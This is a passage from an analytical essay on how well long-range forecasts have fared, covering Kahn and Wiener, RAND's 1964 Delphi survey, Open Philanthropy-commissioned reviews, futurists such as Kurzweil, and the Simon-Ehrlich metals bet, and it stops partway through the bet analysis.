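Unlike Tetlock's experts, most earlier long-range forecasters of technology did not give probabilities. In the 1960s and 1970s, research institutes and government agencies published lists of inventions with predicted dates, often 2000. It is now easier to count how many of these predictions came true than to judge from the counts how good the forecasters were.

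### A hundred "very likely" innovations

The most famous list appeared in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and contains 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Kahn had become well known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research organization that served the US Air Force. He co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned from military strategy to the long-range future a few years later.

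Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a study for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, describes the procedure. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
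2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of them passed.

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two were nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

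The pass mark was strict. A forecast failed if seven judges chose "Okay" and the eighth chose "Not Yet", which gave an average of 2.125. The judges differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred, and disagreed most about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Still, Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, got a similar result when he graded the same list. He judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25% had come close.

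Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were correct in computing and communication, but fewer than about half in each of the others. Albright attributes this difference to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment had been getting cheaper and more capable, and falling costs let more people experiment with them, which kept the trend going. Forecasters could often be right by assuming that this would continue, but no similar trend supported the forecast of human hibernation.

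This explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing the results. The wording of the forecasts may also have contributed to the results. "Pervasive business use of computers" can come true in many more ways than a forecast of putting a person into hibernation for months.

### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each innovation, but they wrote that for every item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. If so, they were badly overconfident. Even untrained people answering general knowledge questions tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

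The sentence may instead mean that Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had a "great likelihood", which could mean a chance of anywhere from 65% to 90%. Muehlhauser admits that it is hard to imagine them expecting nearly all of such a radical list to come true. Kahn and Wiener also denied that the book was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

Muehlhauser nevertheless prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to chances between 17% and 83%, so each of the hundred "very likely" innovations should have had a chance above 83%. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the two casually described ranges were not meant to overlap.

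The Brier score shows how much depends on the choice. If 45% of the innovations happened and a forecaster gave all of them the same probability *p*, then

Brier score = (*p* − 0.45)² + 0.2475

At 92.5%, the middle of the range that Muehlhauser favours, the score is about 0.47. At 77.5%, the middle of the milder range, it is about 0.35. Assigning 50% to every forecast scores 0.25. On Albright's grading, any uniform probability above 50% scores worse than that, so Kahn and Wiener do worse than the 50% baseline under either reading.

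The grading affects the result more than the reading does. If Hines's near misses counted as successes, 74% of the list would have come true, and forecasting 92.5% for every item would score about 0.23. That is slightly better than forecasting 50% for every item, but worse than the 0.19 from forecasting the base rate of 74%.

A single probability for all hundred items also does not distinguish those that happened from those that did not. Grading the 25 "less likely" possibilities the same way would show whether Kahn and Wiener could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, but Albright's panel assessed only the hundred.

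### The expert survey of 1964

Three years before Kahn and Wiener's book, RAND tried a more systematic approach. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting. After each round, the organizers tell the experts how the group answered and why some disagreed, and invite everyone to reconsider. The aim is to share information without letting famous or persuasive members sway the group.

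Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

For most inventions, Gordon and Helmer reported the year by which the typical expert saw an even chance of success. These dates could change by decades between rounds. The date for widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Rewording the question and changes in the panel's membership may explain part of the shift.

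When questions were repeated, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width, but closer agreement did not guarantee accuracy. The automation panel estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. After Gordon and Helmer clarified the question, the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, and the central estimate moved from 1995 to 1990. No machine could do this in 2000, so the experts had become more confident and less accurate. The example also limits Albright's finding about computing, because past trends in cost and capacity were a good guide to how widely businesses would use computers, but not to when a computer would be able to reason.

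Unlike Kahn and Wiener, Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the date by which they were 90% sure an event would happen. This date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance date, so an invention with an even chance of arriving by 2000 would reach 90% only around 2029. But Gordon and Helmer left out much of this uncertainty when they summarized the results in a section called "The World of 2000". They wrote that men "will have landed on Mars", that large-scale ocean farming will have opened up new sources of food, and that regional weather control will be past the experimental stage.

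In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own look back at the survey, Bauman (2020) counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the survey's successes. The failures include control of gravity, which Gordon and Helmer suggested could be used to lift enemy troops off the ground. The population panel deliberately forecast fewer people than past growth implied, but went too low. It expected 8 billion people in 2100, and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. A list of hits and misses like this one can make almost any survey look good or bad, depending on which items the writer picks.

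### Checking 435 forecasts

Open Philanthropy commissioned a more thorough check, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which collected forecasts made at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and established what had happened for 435 of them.

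A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1967 for 2000 had a horizon of 33 years, so the event had to occur between about 1990 and 2010. If it occurred earlier than that, the forecast counted as a failure, even if the forecaster had said "by 2000".

Overall, 152 of the 435 forecasts (about 35%) succeeded. The table shows the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each.

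| Method | Documents | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 3 | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Judging where a trend is heading | 1 | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 5 | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 4 | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Extending a measured trend worked three times as well as asking experts in this comparison, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's survey. The gap may therefore reflect the faults of one early experiment rather than a weakness of expert opinion in general. Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

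Success rates also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded in 19 of 28 cases in a NASA study of space technology but only 2 of 10 in a United Nations report on agriculture, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst methods in the table. Some documents contained too few forecasts to judge. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, had 2 successes out of 3, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had 4 out of 15.

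The effects of method and subject are also hard to separate. The success rate was 41% for population, 40% for natural resources and 37% for technology, but only 19% (17 of 91) for economics. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, and only a tenth from quantitative trends. Scenarios and economic forecasts both did badly, but because they overlap so much, it is unclear whether the cause was the method or the difficulty of predicting the economy. Mullins tried to build a statistical model to predict a forecast's accuracy from its method, subject, horizon and origin, but no combination of these factors worked.

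The success rate was similar at all horizons, at 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20 years. This suggests that the forecasters' advantage over guessing shrank as they looked further ahead, because the 30% rule allows longer forecasts a larger error. The margin is three years on either side at a ten-year horizon and nine years at a thirty-year horizon. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed about 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty.

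Averaged over all horizons, a random guess that treats the event as equally likely in any of 59 years succeeds 21% of the time. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time after the team removed a few extreme errors. Mullins nevertheless concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, mistakenly treating the statistical test's failure to show that expert opinion was worse as evidence that it was better. The baseline is also odd because it assumes that every predicted event will happen eventually, and many never did. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, did not find it convincing either, despite having commissioned the study.

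### Were the forecasters too optimistic?

Mullins found that long-range forecasts predicted events too early and too late about equally often, but the technological forecasts were more optimistic about the pace of change than this suggests. Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which left 236 of the 423 forecasts in this part of the analysis. If a forecast concerned a new technology and the event still hasn't happened, the forecaster expected it too soon, but the calculation leaves out such errors. In 1976, for example, NASA forecast that by 2000 it would be possible to supply large crews in space or on the Moon with life support that recycled everything. Mullins's team found that this was still out of reach in 2017.

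Gordon and Helmer's survey allows a more direct test because the experts gave dates by which they thought an event had a 50% and a 90% chance of happening. If their uncertainty followed a bell curve, an event with a 50% chance of happening by 2000 should have had roughly an 80% chance by 2018, and events with earlier 50% dates should have had a higher chance. But Mullins's team found that the predicted event had occurred in only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts it analysed. The comparison is rough because some forecasts concerned population and other gradual changes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the panels were much too optimistic, even allowing for the uncertainty they had admitted.

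Under the 30% rule, even perfectly calibrated experts with as much uncertainty as these dates imply would have succeeded only about 37% to 50% of the time, depending on the shape of the curve. A success rate of 16% is poor by that standard, but 48% may be about as well as an honest forecaster could do.

Grading problems add to the uncertainty. One of the 1964 forecasts was that by 1984 the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka fits that description, and soldiers had it in 1942. But the original questionnaire item described silent plastic projectiles that a soldier could light with a match and fire singly or in groups, details missing from the short version. Mullins's team set aside 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. In five of them, the event had supposedly happened before anyone made the forecast, probably because the graders and the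 forecasters meant different things.

Mullins also graded 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%, somewhat below the 45% that Albright's panel found. The two studies measured slightly different things. Mullins's sample included forecasts about population and the labour force, and the 30% rule penalized innovations that arrived early, although Kahn and Wiener had written that their innovations would usually come "long before" 2000. With only 32 forecasts, chance alone could also easily account for the difference.

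### Military technology in 2020

A later set of forecasts did much better, at least according to its graders. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gathered 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an army planning project and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average grade was 0.76.

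As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to predict. Forecasts about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors alone scored 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets only 0.50. This supports Albright's finding with evidence from different forecasters, graders and decades, though Kott and Perconti think the reasons for the difference in accuracy are far from obvious.

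The overall score of 76% is harder to interpret. Kott and Perconti compare it with an earlier study by Mullins's group, in which only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study required the event to happen close to the predicted date, while Kott and Perconti asked only whether a working system existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country. A fully tested prototype or experimental use was enough, even if no army had adopted the system. This standard is reasonable, because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, but the different definitions of success probably explain much of the gap between the two scores.

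Other choices also make the score difficult to compare. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to grade and treated cautious ones as firm. When an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they graded the claim that it would be available. Mullins's team instead excluded statements containing "may" or "could". The 81 predictions also include nearly opposite claims from different authors. One predicted an airborne laser that destroys aircraft, and another predicted that no air or ground platform would have laser weapons. The average accuracy of a list that contains both sides of a disagreement is a poor measure of either author's judgment.

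A more serious problem, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that nobody counted the important technologies that the forecasters missed. A forecaster who correctly predicts ten minor improvements but overlooks the weapon that decides the next war would receive a perfect score. Albright's and Mullins's studies have the same limitation, because they also began with a list of predictions and checked what happened to each.

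### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser had hoped that studies like these would show how far Open Philanthropy could trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead. After reviewing them, he mainly concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts.

Many forecasts for 2000 are too vague to grade. Experts in 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also predicted a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That prediction could describe the early internet or the modern one, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. Kahn and Wiener's book includes a forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found disagreed substantially,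 and one counted people from the age of 15.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities or used words such as "likely", which people interpret very differently. Their calibration therefore can't be checked. The dispute over Kahn and Wiener's sentence would not have arisen if they had given a probability for each innovation.

Without a baseline, it is also impossible to tell how difficult the predictions were. Muehlhauser suggests comparing them with a poll of educated people taken at the same time, or with a simple extension of past trends. Nobody appears to have asked ordinary engineers in 1967 which of the hundred innovations they expected. If most engineers would also have predicted business computers and satellite television, then these questions were easy, and the 80% success rate in computing and communication is little evidence that Kahn and Wiener had special insight.

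The forecasters may have had little reason to try for accuracy, since nobody connected with the best-known studies ever checked the results, as far as Muehlhauser could tell. Unlike the Good Judgment Project, none of the studies assigned people to methods at random, so a difference in accuracy between two methods doesn't show that the method caused it.

Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's projects came closest to avoiding these problems, but most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were for events only months away. Open Philanthropy therefore decided to keep recording its own long-range probability forecasts so it could grade them when they came due.

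## Individual futurists and the dispute over how to grade them

In 2022 two writers assessed how well famous futurists had predicted the future. One judged the record fine and the other judged it terrible. They had mostly graded different people and disagreed about what counts as a correct prediction.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He examined futurists' past predictions in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* because a common reply was that people are too bad at long-range prediction for anyone to rely on such arguments. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how past thinkers had done, and warned against choosing only those who became famous for getting something big right.

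Karnofsky therefore chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for something other than their predictions. They were the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and they also wrote a lot of non-fiction about the future. Arb Research, a small consultancy, graded only the non-fiction.

### Three science fiction writers

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Its staff searched these files for predictions, both with software and by hand, and worked with contractors to mark each prediction as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous/near miss". Arb also offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell that their corrections changed.

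The graders rated difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction got 1 if it was already generally known, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, and 5 if it was "prescient" with no trend to go on. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses. "Technical" predictions are about what a technology can do rather than its effects on the economy or culture. "Difficult" predictions are those that scored 4 or 5.

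| Writer | All | Technical | Difficult | Difficult, technical and dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

Karnofsky judged Asimov's track record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein was certain to get one prediction about the common cold right and one wrong, because he predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

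Arb's founder Leech concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022) that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky agreed but admitted that there was no clear benchmark for telling "fine" from "bad".

The difficulty ratings were supposed to help with this, but they are hard to trust. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on their predictions overall, although predictions that contradict conventional wisdom should usually fail more often. The numbers are small, so this may be chance. But the graders already knew the outcomes, and it is easier to call a prediction "prescient" if it came true.

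Hindsight can also make graders too harsh. Leech often smirked at a claim from the 1950s, then realised it had come true under a different name.

### Luu's futurists

Dan Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. Only three had made enough clear predictions to get a meaningful percentage. The business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The others, including Alvin Toffler and Buckminster Fuller, were too vague, looked too far ahead or made too few predictions to score, though Luu found hardly any successes among the claims that could be checked.

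These figures are far below Arb's, partly because Luu graded more strictly. Luu thinks near misses should count as misses, and that Karnofsky was "rounding up" by leaving them out. But if every ambiguous case and near miss in Arb's data counted as a failure, Asimov's success rate would fall only to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%.

Luu's other complaint, about vague claims, is harder to quantify. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a passage made up only of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and another about what "may well" happen. Luu would have graded neither, since nothing could have made them false. Even so, Luu accepts that the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list. The choice of whom to grade therefore explains a good part of the disagreement, and neither sample is much evidence about futurists in general.

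Since everyone on the list had done badly, Luu added some people with better records for comparison. In 2004, Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, made nine predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. In memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives gave no dates that could be scored, but they foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Bryan Caplan, the economist who had criticized Tetlock's questions, reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly waited for others to say something unrealistic and then bet against it. He was also lucky at least once, when he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and Britain left a month into that year.

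According to Luu, Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their subject in detail, had good information from inside large companies, and criticized their own mistakes. The futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything and had a "cocktail party" understanding of the details. Dixon, for example, correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper, but concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

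This resembles Tetlock's contrast between foxes and hedgehogs, though Luu had written nearly all of the essay before reading other people's evaluations of forecasting methods. Luu's finding is still weak evidence about what makes forecasts accurate, because Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, knowing they had been right, and then looked for what they had in common. Steve Ballmer had the same kind of inside information at Microsoft as Gates, yet said there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting a significant market share.

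### Kurzweil grades himself

Kurzweil is the only futurist whose record both Luu and Karnofsky discuss. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in the present tense. Its predictions rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the theory that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next.

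In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books and graded 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups together give a success rate of 86%. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94%, in those two groups, as John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

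Other people's grades were much lower. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, recruited nine volunteers, mostly through the discussion site LessWrong, and divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 claims. A second group of volunteers graded them separately. In 2020 Armstrong organized a similar exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 claims.

| Grader | Claims | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
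|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about a quarter | about two-thirds |
| Luu | 59 for various years | 7% | 93% |

Karnofsky called this record between "mediocre" and "fine", citing the first group's grades for 2009 but not the second group's. Luu thought even the volunteers' figures were too generous. About 12% of the grades for 2019 were a plain "true", but when Luu averaged each claim's grades and rounded to the nearest point on the five-point scale, only 3 of the 105 claims came out as true.

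Averaging pulls the grades towards the middle. If 24 volunteers call a claim "true" and 10 call it "weakly false", the average rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also reduces the share of plainly false claims, from about half of the individual grades to 32 of the 105 claims. Luu also objected that volunteers could skip claims. This is a serious problem for 2009, where only one person graded all 172 claims, but it matters much less for 2019, where 24 of the 34 volunteers graded everything.

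None of these choices brings the result close to 86%. Kurzweil fairly complains that some critics listed a few of his failures and ignored his other predictions, but the volunteers graded the whole set. They also graded his predictions for 2019 clearly lower than those for 2009, as one would expect, since the 2019 predictions looked twice as far ahead.

### Cables, eyeglasses and dictated text

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and other people's comes from the wording of the predictions. One prediction for 2009 was that "cables are disappearing" and that components such as displays and printers communicate by short-distance wireless. Kurzweil marked it correct because wireless devices were spreading and he had not said cables would be gone. But most desktop displays still had a cable in 2009, so a grader who reads the claim about components literally would mark it wrong. "Disappearing"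 also doesn't specify an amount, and the claim about cables would have been about as true in 2005 or 2015.

Kurzweil also marked correct his prediction that people would use eyeglasses that project images onto the retina, since some soldiers had such displays and he had not said they would be common. He was still generous when he had predicted that computers would be "commonly" embedded in clothing and jewellery. His evidence included a travel jacket with 18 pockets for carrying gadgets.

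The prediction that people would create most text by speaking to a computer left less room for interpretation. Kurzweil admitted that this had not happened, but rated the prediction "partially correct" because good dictation apps for phones had appeared in December 2009. Under the rules for a scorable question, it would count as wrong.

A forecaster's score also depends on how graders divide a passage into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's project treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The passage therefore scored 50%, even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

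Some of the correct predictions were also fairly easy to make. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach networks of libraries and information services. But IEEE Spectrum points out that the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. The correct predictions in Luu's sample also tended to be unexciting, such as one that no giant economic collapse would stop growth.

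Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but did not calculate what chance would be. A better baseline would be what other people expected in 1999. One reader of the results remembered reading the book in high school when it came out and marking which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. Muehlhauser had wanted similar judgments from more than one reader for the forecasts of the 1960s.

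### Right idea, wrong date

Many of these predictions described something possible but dated it too early. Arb's figures fit this pattern. Across the three novelists, 51% of predictions about what technology could do were correct, but only 35% of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Scientific American similarly concluded from Asimov's 1964 predictions that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine.

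Kurzweil thinks critics make too much of such delays. He has a $20,000 bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which it must convince people in conversation that it is human. If one passed in 2033, Kurzweil argues, he would lose the bet but would still have been closer to the truth than people who expected it to take centuries. He defends his prediction of a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009 in the same way, because IBM planned to start one up in 2012. That date would have just counted as correct under Mullins's rule, which allowed an error of 30% of the horizon.

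This is a reasonable defence of the supercomputer prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's reason for forecasting. He began studying trends because, he says, most inventions fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum notes that anyone who launched a product around 2000 that depended on widespread speech translation could have been in trouble, even if the idea was sound.

Kurzweil also kept pushing back some of his dates. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029. The predicted date was then 13 years away, up from ten in 2001, so it is hard to call such a prediction "essentially correct" but late.

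Giving probabilities for several dates would settle most of these arguments. Someone who gave the Turing test a 60% chance of being passed by 2029 and 90% by 2035 would lose points on the first forecast if a computer passed in 2033, and do well on the second. Graders would not have to decide afterwards how late a prediction can come true and still count. But apart from Caplan, whose bets came with odds, hardly anyone in these samples gave probabilities. Karnofsky deliberately did not ask Arb to judge how confident the novelists had been. He thinks people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, as Kahn and Wiener did, and look foolish mainly because they sound so sure.

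Karnofsky expects recent forecasts about AI to do better than the novelists' guesses, partly because the forecasters have practised calibration and state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is only as reliable as the forecaster's understanding of the subject. In one Open Philanthropy model, the probability of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing became after 2025. Luu thinks nobody with deep knowledge of computer chips supplied the estimate of that price drop. This dispute offers no evidence that stating probabilities makes a forecast more accurate.

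### Does optimism explain the errors?

None of these gradings isolates the effect of optimism. Nearly everyone on Luu's list expected technology to make life much better, so there was no group of pessimists to compare them with. The futurists also differed from Yegge and Gates in how much they knew, how far ahead they looked and how much change they predicted, any of which could explain their worse results.

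Hopeful assumptions caused some of the errors. When Kurzweil predicted life expectancy, he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual increase at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. But the Microsoft executives were right to expect the internet to change the world.

Luu also took a quick, informal look at some well-known pessimists, and they seemed no more accurate. Many were too vague to score, and most of the others had predicted catastrophes that did not happen.

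## Scarcity against abundance: Ehrlich, Simon and The Limits to Growth

The argument over population and natural resources allows a more direct comparison of optimism and pessimism, because a pessimist and an optimist bet against each other on resource prices over ten years. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, expected a growing population to run short of food and raw materials, while Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, expected people to find or invent more.

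### The famines of the 1970s

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens by saying that the battle to feed humanity is over. It predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone does, and that nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate. Ehrlich estimates that at least 3.5 million people will starve in 1968, and calls this "a mere handful" compared with the number who will be starving in a decade or so.

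Unlike most of the futurists' claims, these had dates and rough quantities. According to a passage quoted in American Vision's *Left Needs Fact Checker*, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were right. If the optimists were right, the existing level of misery would continue for perhaps two decades, so neither case included any improvement.

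According to an online encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, the world death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90, and food consumption per person rose by 24% while the population more than doubled. Famines still killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but the deaths were in the millions. CEI's *The Real Population Bomb*, an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, argues that none of these famines was caused by world food production failing to keep up with population.

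Ehrlich suggested in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. No official statistics exist to check this figure, but even if it is right, it averages five to seven million deaths a year over four decades. The "hundreds of millions" of deaths the book predicted for the 1970s alone would have required at least 20 million a year. Ehrlich was much closer on population, for which the book gave a doubling time of about 37 years and the actual doubling took a little over 40. His large error was about how much food farmers could grow.

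CathNews' *The unrealised horrors of the population explosion* (2015) lists more extreme forecasts, including that 65 million Americans would starve and that "the end" would come within 15 years of 1970. Ehrlich came closest to stating a probability when he said he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". Even money means 50%, so this forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a coin toss. The famine prediction was unqualified, and if we treat it as a 100% forecast, it gets the worst possible Brier score and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

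None of this hurt the book's popularity. It sold over two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on the Tonight Show more than twenty times, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), an affectionate obituary by a friend. In 2015 Ehrlich told an interviewer that he would use even more apocalyptic language if he were writing then (Null, *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)*, 2015).

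### Simon's reasoning

Simon thought that shortages tend to correct themselves. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by using less of it, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. The new mines and substitutes remain after the shortage ends, so the price can settle below its original level. A growing population speeds this up because it includes more people who might solve the problem. A standard example is Bakelite, an early plastic that replaced ivory in billiard balls when ivory became expensive.

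Simon's theory explains why a price should come back down, but not how long that will take. He accepted that prices could rise temporarily and, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, always admitted that he could lose a bet on them.

### Five metals, ten years

In *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two other scientists, John Holdren and John Harte, accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000. The three scientists complained, but the cut later saved them more than $5,000, as Pooley and Tupy point out in HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*.

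The two sides signed a contract in October 1980. On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth of each metal at that September's prices. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay. In symbols,

payment to Simon = $1,000 − Σ $200 × (real price in 1990 / price in 1980)

where the sum runs over the five metals and a negative payment means that Simon pays. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, compare this to a short sale, in which an investor sells something and hopes to buy it back for less. The risks were unequal. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, if the metals became worthless, but there was no limit to what Simon could lose.

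All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The basket was therefore worth $423.93, a fall of 57.6%. Published accounts often give smaller falls, such as 50% (NPR, 2014) and 36% (HumanProgress). The 36% figure probably uses average prices for each year, as does Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). In the Our World in Data figures, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about 20%, but nickel and chromium fell only slightly, and both would have been up if the bet had ended in 1989. US consumer prices rose by nearly 60% during the bet, so Ehrlich needed the metals to rise by that much in dollars to break even.

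Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who generally shared Ehrlich's worries, reviewed the explanations a few months later. Meadows (1991) noted that, as Simon had expected, satellites and fibre optics were replacing copper wires, aluminium and plastic were replacing tin in food packaging, and ceramics were replacing tungsten steel. But mineral prices had also been at a peak in 1980, because the oil shock of the late 1970s had raised the cost of anything that took a lot of energy to produce, and they then fell along with the price of oil. Meadows thought all the explanations were probably partly right.

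### Rerunning the bet

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1998, assuming equal amounts of money in the same five metals and adjusting for consumer prices. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the time, and the decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for the metals.

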